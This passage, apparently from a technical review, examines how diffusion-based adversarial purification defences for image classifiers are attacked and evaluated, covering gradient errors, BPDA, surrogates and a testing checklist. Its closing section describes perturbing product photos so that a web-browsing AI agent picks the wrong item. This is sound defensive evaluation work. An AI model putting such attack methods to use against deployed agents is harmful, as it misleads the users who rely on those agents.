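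In the column where any failure counts, robust accuracy levels off as the number of copies grows. For DiffPure, one more image survives at 128 copies than at ten, although Kassis and colleagues describe a steady decline. If the attack tested 128 copies after each of its 100 updates, each surviving image passed 12,800 purifications without an error. About one image in six therefore seems to resist this attack under almost every noise draw, though a better attack might still break some of them.

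### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Kassis and colleagues used a perturbation limit of 4/255, 100 updates, 16 draws per gradient and eight purifications per classification decision. The table compares their results with the original ones from Nie and colleagues.

| Classifier | Adjoint gradient, original test | Exact gradient, worst of eight | Exact gradient, majority of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
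| DeiT-S | 43.18% | 21.09% | 32.81% |

These experiments do not include a single test with exact gradients, so they cannot separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of how the verdict is reached. The majority figures are probably the fairer comparison, because an attacker cannot win a vote with one lucky draw. Du and colleagues measured 34% for WideResNet-50-2 with exact gradients, averaging the classifier's output over 50 purifications of each of 100 images. This agrees with 29.69% within sampling error.

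DiffPure has also lost its advantage over adversarial training here. Nie and colleagues listed the best adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 at 39.25%, almost ten points above the majority result. The corresponding figure for DeiT-S was 35.50%, less than three points above, so the comparison there is inconclusive.

The DeiT-S experiment also tested DiffAttack's extra reconstruction loss with corrected gradients. The extra loss weakened the attack, leaving robustness at 25.00% by the worst-of-eight test and 42.21% by majority.

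### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Kassis and colleagues support their experiments with a theoretical argument. The diffusion model's score network is trained and makes errors, so an attacker can look for inputs that cause them. Advocates of purification expect the model to return natural-looking images whatever the attacker does to the input, which assumes that the score network estimates the right direction at every noisy image.

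Their Theorem 3.1 states that a gradient attack optimises the entire reverse process, so that the purifier itself produces images that the classifier gets wrong. The proof is easier to follow if only the final purified image $u$ is considered, rather than the whole path of noisy images. Let $g(x,z)$ be the purified image for input $x$ and noise draws $z$, $p(u\,|\,x)$ the distribution of purified images, and $h(u)$ the probability that the classifier assigns to wrong labels. The attacker wants to raise the average of $h$ over the noise, whose gradient has two equivalent forms:

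$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[h(g(x,z))\right] = \int h(u)\,\nabla_x\, p(u\,|\,x)\,du = \mathbb{E}_z\left[J_z^{\top}\,\nabla h(g(x,z))\right]$$

In the integral, $h(u)$ is a fixed weight for each possible purifier output, and changing the input changes only how likely each output is. Kassis and colleagues conclude from this that the attack targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier. They then rewrite the integral as an average over noise draws, which gives the expression on the right.

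The calculation is correct, and it justifies averaging exact gradients. But the form the attacker computes contains both the classifier's gradient, $\nabla h$, and the purifier's Jacobian, $J_z$. Since the two forms are equal, the integral alone does not make the purifier the target. The attacker also never alters the score network's weights. The theorem describes them as changing with the input only to express that the network responds differently to different images.

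The result also holds for any sufficiently smooth random defence, because it is the EOT identity of Athalye and colleagues applied to a purifier. For example, the same equation applies to a defence that only adds Gaussian noise to the image. In the integral form, the attacker shifts the distribution of noisy images towards those that the classifier gets wrong, even though there is no diffusion model to steer.

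The theorem also doesn't imply that an attack will succeed. A purifier that returned the same picture for every input would be useless, but it would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and an attack on it would fail because the gradient would be zero. The theorem therefore places no lower limit on how much an attacker can achieve with changes of 8/255. That depends on the size of $J_z$ and on the classifier, which only experiments can measure.

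The experiments support a weaker version of the claim. Including the purifier's derivative lowered majority-vote accuracy by 33 points compared with BPDA, so the attacker gains a great deal from knowing how the purifier responds. Chen and colleagues' analysis of successful attacks suggests that the classifier matters too, since it was still vulnerable to the part of the perturbation that the purifier left in place. Showing the purified images to an unrelated classifier would help settle how much each contributes. If that classifier also got them wrong, the purifier must have changed the images' content.

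### How much protection comes from randomness?

According to Kassis and colleagues, Liu and colleagues hold that randomness hides the classifier's weaknesses from the attacker. In Liu and colleagues' own test, which supported this view, 56.25% of images survived the attack with 20 purifications. The DiffGrad attack reduced this to 30.86%, so randomness protects fewer images than it seemed to, although this does not disprove the explanation.

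Kassis and colleagues give a similar reason for the robustness that remains under a majority vote. They argue that the purifier's noise dilutes ordinary perturbations, so they fail to affect most draws. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the protection is strong enough to be useful.

*ADBM* allows a closer look at which noise matters because it also compares the random DDPM sampler with the deterministic DDIM sampler on shorter denoising runs. The only noise both samplers use is the initial noise.

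| Denoising steps | Robust accuracy, DDIM | Robust accuracy, DDPM | Clean accuracy, DDIM | Clean accuracy, DDPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.41% | not reported | 91.80% | 17.58% |
| 5 | 42.16% | 31.25% | 92.38% | 68.75% |
| 10 | 41.02% | 41.02% | 92.18% | 84.77% |
| 100 | 41.21% | 45.83% | 93.50% | 90.49% |

With DDIM, robust accuracy hardly changed between 100 steps and one. When there is only one step, the attacker can compute the gradient by ordinary backpropagation, without recomputing a long chain or approximating anything, and the gradient can't vanish over a hundred steps. Robust accuracy was still 41.41%. Most of DiffPure's remaining robustness therefore does not depend on a gradient that is hard to compute, or on noise added during denoising, since DDIM adds none.

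The DDPM results are harder to interpret because an image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack cannot count as robust. Robust accuracy fell when the sampler took fewer steps, but so did accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the purifier was returning poor images.

Noise added at the start of purification could protect an image by covering the perturbation, so that the denoiser removes both, or by making the defence unpredictable, so that the attacker has to find a perturbation that works for many draws of the noise. Giving the attacker the noise in advance would help to separate these effects. If robustness then disappeared, it would have depended on unpredictability. The result would explain how the defence works but wouldn't measure its strength in use, because the attacker would know more than the usual white-box rules allow.

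### Retraining the diffusion model

*ADBM* attributes DiffPure's weakness to how its diffusion model was trained. The model learned to denoise clean images, but the defence gives it attacked ones. DiffPure adds noise to make the two look alike, but an amount small enough to preserve the picture does not fully hide the difference. *ADBM* proposes training the model to recover clean originals from noised adversarial images.

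An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the noise $\varepsilon$ in an image. At the noise level where purification starts, the retrained model instead learns to predict

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha(t^*)}{1-\alpha(t^*)}}\;\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the adversarial perturbation. This is everything that separates the noised, attacked image from a scaled copy of the clean one, so subtracting it would remove the perturbation along with the noise. With DiffPure's schedule at $t^*=0.1$, the factor in front of $\delta$ is about 2.9. A perturbation of 8/255 then shifts the prediction for a pixel by about 0.18, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the noise. The model has to detect a small pattern under much stronger noise. In the training formula, the weight on $\delta$ falls to zero as denoising approaches the clean image.

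The researchers produce the perturbations with three steps of PGD against the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. They hold the noise and the noise level constant while making each perturbation and updating the model on it, which avoids averaging over many draws. Retraining takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training. Most of the benefit disappeared when they generated the perturbations without the classifier, or let either the noise or its level vary.

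The evaluation used PGD with exact gradients, 200 updates and 20 draws. DiffPure and the retrained model both took five DDIM steps and protected a WideResNet-70-16. The table also shows the undefended classifier and the adversarially trained classifier that scored best under the per-pixel limit. The $\ell_1$ limit restricts the total change to the image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_1$, 12 | $\ell_2$, 1 |
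|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| Retrained diffusion model | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Retraining raised robust accuracy by 5.5 points under the per-pixel limit. Each figure has a reported variation of about two points, so this comparison alone would be only moderately convincing. But the retrained model also did better under the other two limits, which were not used in training, and *ADBM* reports similar results on three more data sets. With one DDIM step instead of five, the gain under the per-pixel limit shrank to 2.7 points.

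A theorem in the paper shows that, for a one-step sampler, the expected squared distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most a constant times the training loss, so a loss of zero would mean perfect purification. The theorem assumes that the loss is small on the attacker's image, but an attacker who can differentiate the model tries to prevent that. The loss also cannot reach zero, because noise destroys detail and several clean images can fit the same noisy one. Like Theorem 3.1, this result does not establish how the trained network behaves under attack, so the case for retraining depends on the measured gain.

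### Is the remaining robustness useful?

Kassis and colleagues write in their abstract that purification "collapses" once testers account for randomness and repeated attempts. The word fits the worst-of-ten result of 17.19% well, particularly for a system that lets an attacker submit an image as often as they like. It fits less well for a single attempt or a majority vote, where roughly 35% to 48% of CIFAR-10 images are still classified correctly under attacks that fool an undefended classifier every time.

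Adversarial training is clearly better if the defender knows which kind of attack to expect. Under the per-pixel limit, it beats the retrained purifier by 23 points. The purifier does better under the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits, where the adversarially trained classifier keeps only 8.48% and 28.98% accuracy. That classifier was trained only on per-pixel perturbations, so training on all three kinds might narrow the gap. The comparison also uses different attacks, AutoAttack against the adversarially trained classifier and PGD against the purifiers, because each is usually stronger against that kind of defence.

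The evidence for retraining does not yet show that it helps against repeated attempts. Kassis and colleagues expect their findings to extend to most purifiers that build on DiffPure, but they did not attack a purifier whose diffusion model had been retrained. A gain of five points in average accuracy could leave the worst-of-ten result almost unchanged if most images were still misclassified at least once in ten attempts.

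*ADBM* also makes a practical case for purification using attacks that have no access to gradients. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, average accuracy under three query attacks and one transfer attack was 92.20% for DiffPure, 93.21% for the retrained model, and 81.38% for the best adversarially trained classifier. These results are relevant to a system whose purifier stays secret, but they are weak evidence of how many images have adversarial examples. Random noise makes it harder for a query attacker to tell whether a small change helped, and the transferred images were crafted against a classifier without a purifier.

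The case against viability also depends on which changes an attacker may make. Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to between 0% and about 3% with an attack that limits visible difference instead of the change to each pixel, so their result concerns the threat model rather than the gradient.

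## Why did purifiers guided by the input lose the most?

Guided purifiers lost the most because their first tests gave the attacker the least information about the purifier. GDMP had 90.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack that ignored the purifier, and attacks that differentiated through it reduced this to about 20%. MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy fell from 92.67% to 25.78%, though the two tests differed in more than the gradient. Guidance also adds a route from the input to the output that ordinary differentiation code leaves out, and in MimicDiffusion it is the only route.

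### Two purifiers that look back at the input

Designers add guidance so that a purifier can use more noise without losing the object in the picture. At each denoising step, the purifier also moves the image towards the input it received:

$$u_{k+1} = \Phi_k(u_k, z_k) - s_k\,\nabla_{u} D(u_k, c)$$

Here $\Phi_k$ is the ordinary denoising step, $c$ is the guide, $D$ measures how much the image differs from the guide, and $s_k$ sets the strength of the pull.

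*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced GDMP, which adds noise to the input, as DiffPure does, and also uses the input to guide denoising. On CIFAR-10, it adds 36 steps of noise, removes them, and repeats this four times. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* describes the guide as a copy of the attacked image at the current noise level. GDMP measures the distance between the guide and the image being denoised using either the squared difference between pixels or SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

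Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) designed the *MimicDiffusion* purifier to keep the perturbation out of the chain of images altogether. It generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide, during the middle part of denoising.

The input can therefore reach the loss in two ways:

$$\text{through the noised image:}\quad x_a \to u_0 \to u_1 \to \cdots \to u_N \to L$$

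$$\text{through the guidance at step } k\text{:}\quad x_a \to c \to u_{k+1} \to \cdots \to u_N \to L$$

In DiffPure, the input affects the output only through the noised image. In GDMP, it also does so through a separate guidance path at every step, and the exact gradient is the sum over all of these paths. MimicDiffusion has only the guidance paths.

### One guided step, differentiated

With a squared distance, $D(u,c) = \|u-c\|^2$, the gradient of $D$ is $2(u-c)$. Writing $\gamma$ for $2s_k$ gives

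$$u_{k+1} = \Phi_k(u_k,z_k) - \gamma\,(u_k - c), \qquad \frac{\partial u_{k+1}}{\partial u_k} = J_k - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{\partial u_{k+1}}{\partial c} = \gamma I.$$

The terms $-\gamma I$ and $\gamma I$ come from second derivatives of $D$, because the guidance is already a gradient and the attacker has to differentiate it again. Kassis and colleagues point out that, by default, differentiation software computes the guidance, discards the record of how it depended on the two images, and then treats it as a constant.

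Suppose a pixel has $u_k = 0.6$, its guide is $c = 0.4$, $\gamma = 0.2$, and the unguided step multiplies the pixel by 0.9. The guided step returns $0.9(0.6) - 0.2(0.6 - 0.4) = 0.54 - 0.04 = 0.50$. Its derivatives are $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ with respect to $u_k$ and 0.2 with respect to $c$. Software that treats the guidance term, $-0.04$, as a constant computes these derivatives as 0.9 and 0.

The error grows over a longer chain. The next table gives the derivative of the output with respect to the input after ten such steps, ignoring the small rescaling when noise is added. It covers two patterns. An unguided step keeps 90% of one and 50% of the other. These numbers are illustrative, not GDMP's settings.

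| Start of the chain and gradient | Unguided step keeps 90% | Unguided step keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Noised input, complete gradient | 0.676 | 0.286 |
| Noised input, guidance treated as constant | 0.349 | 0.001 |
| Pure noise, complete gradient | 0.648 | 0.286 |
| Pure noise, guidance treated as constant | 0 | 0 |

The incomplete gradient is too small by a factor of two for the first pattern and nearly 300 for the second, and this imbalance can reverse the gradient's sign at a pixel. Suppose the first pattern brightens two pixels equally, the second brightens one and darkens the other, and the classifier's gradient is $(1, -0.6)$. The complete gradient is $(0.364, -0.093)$, while the incomplete one is about $(0.071, 0.069)$. An attacker using the incomplete gradient moves the second pixel the wrong way and raises the loss by $0.27\,\eta$ per step instead of $0.46\,\eta$. If the chain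 starts from pure noise, this attacker has no gradient to follow.

The table also shows that guidance can hurt the defender, because it can preserve the perturbation along with the object. Ten unguided steps would leave only 0.1% of the second pattern, but guidance keeps restoring it from the attacked image, so 28.6% survives.

### How GDMP's score fell

"Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification" (GDMP) warned that running an image through a network many times might obfuscate gradients. Its main test avoided this problem by giving the attacker access to the classifier but not the purifier. Robust accuracy in that test was 88.74% without guidance and about 90% with guidance by either distance measure, so guidance seemed to help slightly. Robustness was much lower in later tests where the attacker also had access to the purifier. All the results below are single tests with the WideResNet-28-10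 classifier at 8/255.

| Attack on GDMP | Gradient through the purifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, original test | None | 90.06% |
| BPDA, Lee and Kim | Identity | 75.59% |
| PGD, Lee and Kim | Surrogate process | 24.06% |
| AutoAttack, Kassis and colleagues | Exact, with DiffGrad | 19.53% |

Most of the drop came when Lee and Kim replaced BPDA with a surrogate that includes the purifier's response. Missing guidance gradients can't explain that part. Lee and Kim also compared types of guidance under surrogate gradients and, according to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection*, found GDMP most robust without guidance. Guidance no longer had the advantage it had shown in the original test.

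Kassis and colleagues attribute most of their further improvement to the guidance gradients, which they say all earlier attacks lacked. They report an improvement of five points, measured from 24.53%, which is again Lee and Kim's mean plus one standard deviation. Measured from the mean itself, the improvement is 4.5 points, with a standard error of about three. They also changed the attack and the number of noise draws. The single tests therefore give little evidence that the guidance gradients mattered.

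They also measured the gradient directly on one CIFAR-10 image and found that leaving out guidance produced a relative error above 10,000 at GDMP's usual noise level. They conclude that such a gradient is essentially meaningless for an attack. But an error that large requires the incomplete gradient to be about ten thousand times as long as the complete one, and PGD does not use the gradient's length. If earlier attacks did omit guidance, as Kassis and colleagues say, their gradients were still good enough to fool GDMP on most images.

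Stricter tests show larger drops.

| Test of GDMP on CIFAR-10 | Earlier gradient code | BPDA | DiffGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 20 purifications fails, WideResNet-28-10 | 40.97% | not reported | 10.55% |
| Worst of ten, WideResNet-70-16 | 36.91% | 27.73% | 7.03% |
| Majority of ten, WideResNet-70-16 | not reported | 53.52% | 16.8% |

Wang and colleagues originally reported the 36.91%, and Kassis and colleagues swapped it with DiffPure's 31.05%. DiffGrad corrected several faults at once, so these drops do not isolate the effect of the guidance path either.

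DiffHammer's selection of noise draws weakened the attack on GDMP. With DiffGrad's gradients, DiffHammer left 25.39% of images correctly classified under a majority vote, compared with 16.8% for ordinary AutoAttack, a difference of 22 of the 256 images.

GDMP's low scores on CIFAR-10 may be due less to guidance than to how little noise it adds. On DiffPure's schedule, 36 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with 0.32 for DiffPure, although GDMP does this four times. On ImageNet, where GDMP purifies once over 45 steps, the two defences were about equally robust. With the DeiT-S classifier, GDMP scored 20.70% by the worst of eight and 32.83% by majority vote, both within half a point of DiffPure. Neither defence did well against the attack that limits visible difference, which left GDMP with at most 0.39% by majority vote on either data set.

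### What MimicDiffusion's distance does to the gradient

Song and colleagues chose the Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences between pixels. Its gradient is +1 or −1 for each pixel, depending only on which image is brighter there. If the purifier's current estimate of a pixel is 0.50, the clean value 0.40 and the attacked value 0.43, the gradient is +1 for both the clean and the attacked image, so the perturbation doesn't affect the guidance at that pixel. With a squared distance, the gradient would be 0.20 for the clean image and 0.14 for the attacked one.

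This protection ends when the estimate gets close to the input, and guidance is meant to bring it close. At an estimate of 0.42, the sign is +1 for the clean image and −1 for the attacked image, so guidance pulls the pixel the wrong way at full strength. Song and colleagues therefore stop guidance for the last fifth of denoising and add a second guide, which compares the two images after enlarging them fourfold. They expect enlargement to increase the distance between the images. But they use bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a fixed weighted sum of old ones. This enlarges the perturbation along with the picture, so it doesn't guarantee that the signs will agree.

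The sign function also creates a problem for the attacker that Kassis and colleagues do not discuss. A small enough change to the input leaves every sign unchanged, so by the published formula the purified image does not change either. The exact derivative with respect to the input is therefore zero almost everywhere, even with second derivatives enabled. Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient. An attacker could get around it by using BPDA for the sign function alone.

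### The published tests of MimicDiffusion

Song and colleagues attacked their purifier using AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. With WideResNet-28-10, accuracy was 93.32% on clean images and 92.67% under attack. Such a small drop is reason to suspect that the attack was weak. If it used the adjoint solver in the same way as on DiffPure, it followed the chain back to the starting noise, which does not depend on the attacker's image. The solver would have to treat the guide as a separate input to obtain a gradient for it.

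BPDA, which does not depend on the guidance path, also left accuracy at 92.00%. This is weak support for the defence, since DiffPure had also looked far more robust under BPDA than it was. The supplement to *MimicDiffusion* (2024) reports a stronger attack, PGD with a surrogate process, which reduced accuracy from 91.41% on clean images to 80.86%. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the same kind of attack reduced it from 62.25% to 51.14%.

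Kassis and colleagues hypothesise that the original attack had no meaningful gradient. Song and colleagues' own comparison of designs complicates this explanation.

| Guides and distance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Better single guide, Euclidean | 86.42% | 16.7% |
| Better single guide, Manhattan | 88.39% | 22.78% |
| Both guides, Euclidean | 91.03% | 57.07% |
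| Both guides, Manhattan | 91.30% | 89.10% |

With both guides, switching to the Manhattan distance raised robust accuracy by 32 points and hardly affected clean accuracy. Song and colleagues attribute the gain to the protection that the signs give, but robust accuracy would also rise if the attacker lost the gradient. With one guide, however, the attack succeeded on most images despite the Manhattan distance. Either the code supplied a gradient that the published formula lacks, or much of the success came from Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that needs no gradient.

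### The retest with guidance gradients

Kassis and colleagues attacked MimicDiffusion using AutoAttack with DiffGrad. They averaged each gradient over 128 draws and judged each attack on 128 purified copies. With WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy was 2.73% when one misclassified copy counted as a failure and 25.78% by majority vote. The larger WideResNet-70-16 allows a comparison with the other purifiers at the same number of copies.

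| Purifier | Any of 128 copies fails | Majority of 128 copies |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 17.58% | 47.72% |
| GDMP | 5.47% | 32.81% |
| MimicDiffusion | 4.3% | 27.73% |

Kassis and colleagues give this classifier's published score as 92.26%, which is the result under the $\ell_2$ limit. Its score under the per-pixel limit is 92.53%.

The fall from 92.67% to 2.73% reflects more than the missing gradient. The stricter test also counts ordinary errors, and Kassis and colleagues do not report how many clean images would pass it. The majority result is better evidence of a stronger attack. MimicDiffusion still lost about two-thirds of its images there, so its published robustness was far too high.

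The guidance gradients' share of that loss is unknown, because the retest also used more noise draws than usual and Kassis and colleagues do not report the same attack with the guidance derivatives switched off. They also do not explain how their gradient passed through the sign function. To settle both points, one could run the attack on the same images with the derivatives on and off, and check whether the guidance path returns a nonzero gradient.

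## What should a test of a purifier include?

A test should show that the attacker's gradient is correct, that the attack made full use of it, and that the result does not depend on a lucky noise draw. Published recommendations cover most of this but are spread over several papers. Together, they form a procedure in which each step can reveal a different mistake.

| Step | Mistake it can reveal |
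|---|---|
| Compare each recomputed image with the saved one | The backward pass uses the wrong image, time or noise |
| Compare the gradient with finite differences, noise fixed | The code leaves out a path from the input to the loss |
| Double the number of noise draws | The averaged gradient is still too noisy |
| Refine the surrogate, if the attack uses one | Long denoising steps distort the gradient |
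| Run BPDA on the same images | The supposedly exact gradient is useless to the attacker |
| Run the attack for longer, with restarts | The attack stopped too early |
| Allow larger perturbations | The attack fails for reasons unrelated to the perturbation limit |
| Judge the saved images with fresh noise | Lucky draws count as successes |

### Checking the gradient with the noise fixed

Kassis and colleagues compare recomputed images with saved ones, and Du and colleagues compare gradients from checkpointing with those from ordinary backpropagation. Both checks can miss an incomplete gradient. If the software treats a purifier's guidance as a constant, checkpointing and ordinary backpropagation both leave out the gradient through the guidance, so their results agree but are wrong.

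Finite differences avoid this problem because they use only the purifier's outputs. The tester picks a direction $v$, moves the image a small distance $h$ each way along it, and measures the loss for both copies:

$$\frac{L(x+hv) - L(x-hv)}{2h} \approx v^{\top}\nabla_x L$$

In the ten-step example with the drift $x - x^3$, moving the starting point from 0.50 to 0.51 makes the chain end at 0.85531, and moving it to 0.49 makes the chain end at 0.84168. Dividing the difference by the 0.02 between the two starting points gives 0.681, which matches the derivative from checkpointing and rules out the adjoint method's 0.560.

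Both runs must use the same noise. If fresh noise gave each output a standard deviation of only 0.01, the estimate in this example would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is larger than the derivative.

A test can start with a short chain, but it needs more than one step. If a guided purifier's unguided step keeps 90% of a change and its guidance has strength $\gamma = 0.2$, the complete derivative after one step is $0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9$. Code that treats the guidance as a constant also returns 0.9, so a one-step test would miss the mistake. After ten steps, the mistake is obvious because the complete derivative is 0.676 and the incomplete one is 0.349.

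Finite differences require only forward runs, so memory does not limit the length of the chain. The tester can repeat the check over all 100 steps, where an error that builds up slowly, such as a mismatch between two clocks, can grow large enough to detect.

Rounding errors dominate the estimate if the distance $h$ is very small, and the curvature of the loss distorts it if $h$ is large. Trying several values helps in choosing $h$ and also reveals functions that change in jumps. For the sign function in MimicDiffusion's guidance, a tiny $h$ usually gives zero, which matches the exact derivative, while a larger $h$ shows that the output does respond to the input.

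A single random direction can miss an error that affects only a few pixels, so the tester should try several. The tester should also try the direction that PGD would take, which is the sign of the computed gradient $\tilde{g}$. If $\tilde{g}$ is exact, the loss rises along this direction at a rate of $\sum_i |\tilde{g}_i|$. A much slower rise means the entries have the wrong signs or sizes. If the loss falls, PGD would be moving the image the wrong way.

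### Choosing the number of draws

A gradient can pass all these checks for fixed noise and still vary too much between draws. Kassis and colleagues measured this variation for DiffPure on one CIFAR-10 image. For each number of draws $N$, they computed 20 independent averages $g_1, \dots, g_{20}$, found the distance from each average to the one farthest from it, and took the mean:

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \max_j \|g_i - g_j\|_2$$

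The variation fell steeply at first and levelled off at around 64 draws. They recommend ten draws as a practical default on CIFAR-10 and 64 to 128 for evaluating a new attack. On ImageNet they recommend eight, or more if time allows, because eight was the most that fit on their graphics card at once.

One image is weak evidence for a general rule, and this distance does not measure how many signs change. A tester could instead compute two independent averages and count the pixels where their signs differ, giving more weight to pixels with large gradients. The final test is robust accuracy. It did not change when *ADBM* doubled its draws, which is better evidence that 20 draws were enough for that attack than any property of the gradient alone.

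### When exact gradients take too long

A tester who runs out of memory should switch to checkpointing rather than use a surrogate process. As Kassis and colleagues point out, a surrogate keeps the activations of its whole shortened chain, while checkpointing keeps those of one segment at a time. A surrogate is useful when checkpointing fits in memory but would take too many days.

The tester should then keep shortening the surrogate's steps until robust accuracy stops falling. This rule would have shown that Lee and Kim's four-step and 20-step surrogates were both too coarse, because accuracy was still falling at 20 steps.

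A plateau does not prove that the surrogate has become accurate. Longer chains can make the gradient noisier, which may cancel the benefit of shorter steps. An attack with too few updates could also level off, whatever its gradient. Repeating part of the test with exact gradients helps rule out both problems.

At the speeds Du and colleagues measured, attacking 500 images through a surrogate takes about 33 hours on one machine. Attacking 100 of those images again with exact gradients takes 30 more hours, compared with 150 hours for all 500. The difference between the two attacks' success rates on those 100 images gives an estimate of how many successes the surrogate missed.

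### Comparing the attack with BPDA

An attack that accounts for how the purifier's output changes with its input should do at least as well as BPDA, which ignores this. If it does worse, the tester should suspect a fault in the attack.

Kassis and colleagues' main results table seems to contain such a case. It lists DiffPure's robust accuracy under the worst-of-ten test as 36.91% for an attack with full gradients and 32.81% for BPDA, but the two figures come from different experiments. Wang and colleagues produced the first with PGD, using gradients from a surrogate. The BPDA figure is not credited to another paper and apparently comes from Kassis and colleagues' own AutoAttack run.

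The 36.91% is also one of the two swapped figures and belongs to GDMP. With the figures corrected, the other purifier is the suspicious case.

| Purifier | PGD, Wang and colleagues (corrected) | BPDA, Wang and colleagues | BPDA, Kassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 31.05% | 36.72% | 32.81% |
| GDMP | 36.91% | 51.95% | 27.73% |

For DiffPure, the gap between 31.05% and 32.81% is smaller than its standard error of about 3.6 points. For GDMP, BPDA in one paper beat the supposedly full gradient in the other by nine points, which is hard to attribute to chance. But in Wang and colleagues' own experiments, PGD beat BPDA on both purifiers. The nine-point gap could therefore come from the attack procedure or the version of the purifier rather than from the gradient.

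The comparison must use the same attack, images and success criterion for both gradients. The tester should also compare results image by image, because if BPDA breaks many images that the exact-gradient attack misses, the exact-gradient attack has a weakness even if it is stronger on average. An attacker can use either method, so an image should count as broken if either one produces a perturbation that still works when the purifier draws fresh noise.

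A correct gradient can also fail this check. For an energy-based purifier with leaky ReLU, the exact gradient equals BPDA's, so the two attacks should perform equally well. If a purifier relies on a sign function or JPEG compression, its exact gradient may be zero, and BPDA could then do better. Replacing only that function on the backward pass, while keeping exact derivatives for everything else, fixes this problem.

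### What Square Attack could not rule out

Square Attack does not use gradients, so faulty gradients cannot weaken it. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 85.42% under Square Attack and 70.64% under the white-box attack with adjoint gradients. DiffPure therefore did not show the usual warning sign of gradient masking, which is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one.

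The result shows only that the adjoint gradient was more useful than random search, not that it was accurate. Attacks with exact gradients later reduced DiffPure's single-test accuracy to between about 44% and 48%, so any faulty gradient that left accuracy between those values and 85% would have passed the same check. Even BPDA would have passed, since Lee and Kim measured 81.45% with it.

Random purification also weakens Square Attack, because the noise makes it hard to tell which changes helped. A high score under this attack therefore has several possible explanations, although a low score would have been strong evidence against DiffPure.

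### Judging the saved images

Purifying the saved images again, as Du and colleagues do, removes attack successes that came from a lucky random draw. In an example they plot, the first misclassified image had a much lower loss than images the attack reached later, so its success was less stable. For their energy-based purifier, this separate check took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for the standard evaluation.

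They tested how much repeated purification steadies the result in three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images, protected by DiffPure.

| Purifications per verdict | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 5.36 points |
| 50 | 55.00% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 1.67 points |

Averaging the classifier's output over 50 purifications removed most of the variation between trials but could not correct for the choice of images. Robust accuracy was about 57% on these 60 images and 41.76% on the full set of 510 under the same type of attack. With 60 images, the standard error from sampling is more than six percentage points, however often each image is purified. A test therefore needs enough images as well as enough purifications.

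A test should score clean accuracy and robust accuracy by the same rule. Kassis and colleagues report worst-of-N robust accuracy but always measure clean accuracy with one purification. Part of the drop in their table, from 89.06% on clean images to 17.19% on attacked ones, therefore comes from ordinary errors that repeated purification exposes even in clean images.

### What tests of recent defences can support

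Tests of several defences published in 2025 still relied on approximate gradients. A frequency-domain purifier from May 2025 and the method in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* from June 2025 were both tested using a surrogate process. VideoPure, a video purifier from January 2025, was tested using BPDA and DiffAttack.

Apart from sampling noise, robust accuracy measured with a surrogate gradient is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and may be fairly close to it. In Du and colleagues' tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the exact gradient lowered accuracy by about nine points more than the surrogate did. A test with a surrogate can therefore show that a defence is weak, but it cannot confirm an improvement of a few points over an earlier purifier.

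Comparing two purifiers with the same surrogate can still be unfair, because the surrogate's error can differ between them. In Lee and Kim's experiments, a four-step surrogate overstated the robustness of a deterministic purifier by less than one percentage point and that of random DiffPure by at least 16 points. A new purifier could appear more robust only because the surrogate approximates it less accurately.

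The ImageNet results for sample-specific noise injection deserve more caution, because memory limited the attack to ten calls to the diffusion model per iteration. Lee and Kim's ImageNet attack on DiffPure had the same limit, and they reported much higher robust accuracy than Du and colleagues later measured with exact gradients and more updates.

Sample-specific noise injection estimates how much noise each image needs, so the input can affect the output through the noise level as well as through the noised image. An exact-gradient attack has to differentiate through both paths, and comparing its gradient with finite differences would show whether it does.

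VideoPure's BPDA results give only a loose upper limit on its robustness, since BPDA has overstated the robustness of image purifiers by more than 40 points. How useful its DiffAttack results are depends on whether the evaluation used DiffAttack's recomputation or its adjoint code. Either way, the extra reconstruction loss may have weakened the attack, so a test should also include PGD on the classification loss alone.

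### A fuller test on pages read by an AI agent

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* combines many of these checks. It tests purifiers that protect an AI agent, a program that views a web page as an image and acts on it. Each page shows five products, and the agent has to pick the one it was asked for. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent pick it instead. This limit is eight times the usual one on CIFAR-10, so the researchers asked two people to identify the products. They recognised the altered photos at least as accurately as the clean ones.

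The main attack computed exact gradients with checkpointing and ran for 60 updates, with two noise draws per update. For each page, the researchers made two perturbations, one restricted to smooth, low-frequency patterns. They also kept the best perturbation from an attacker who did not know about the purifier, and scored the defence against whichever of the three perturbations worked best.

The table covers two purifiers. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the areas that the agent's model attends to, and is run with four network evaluations. The other adds the same amount of noise everywhere and uses two.

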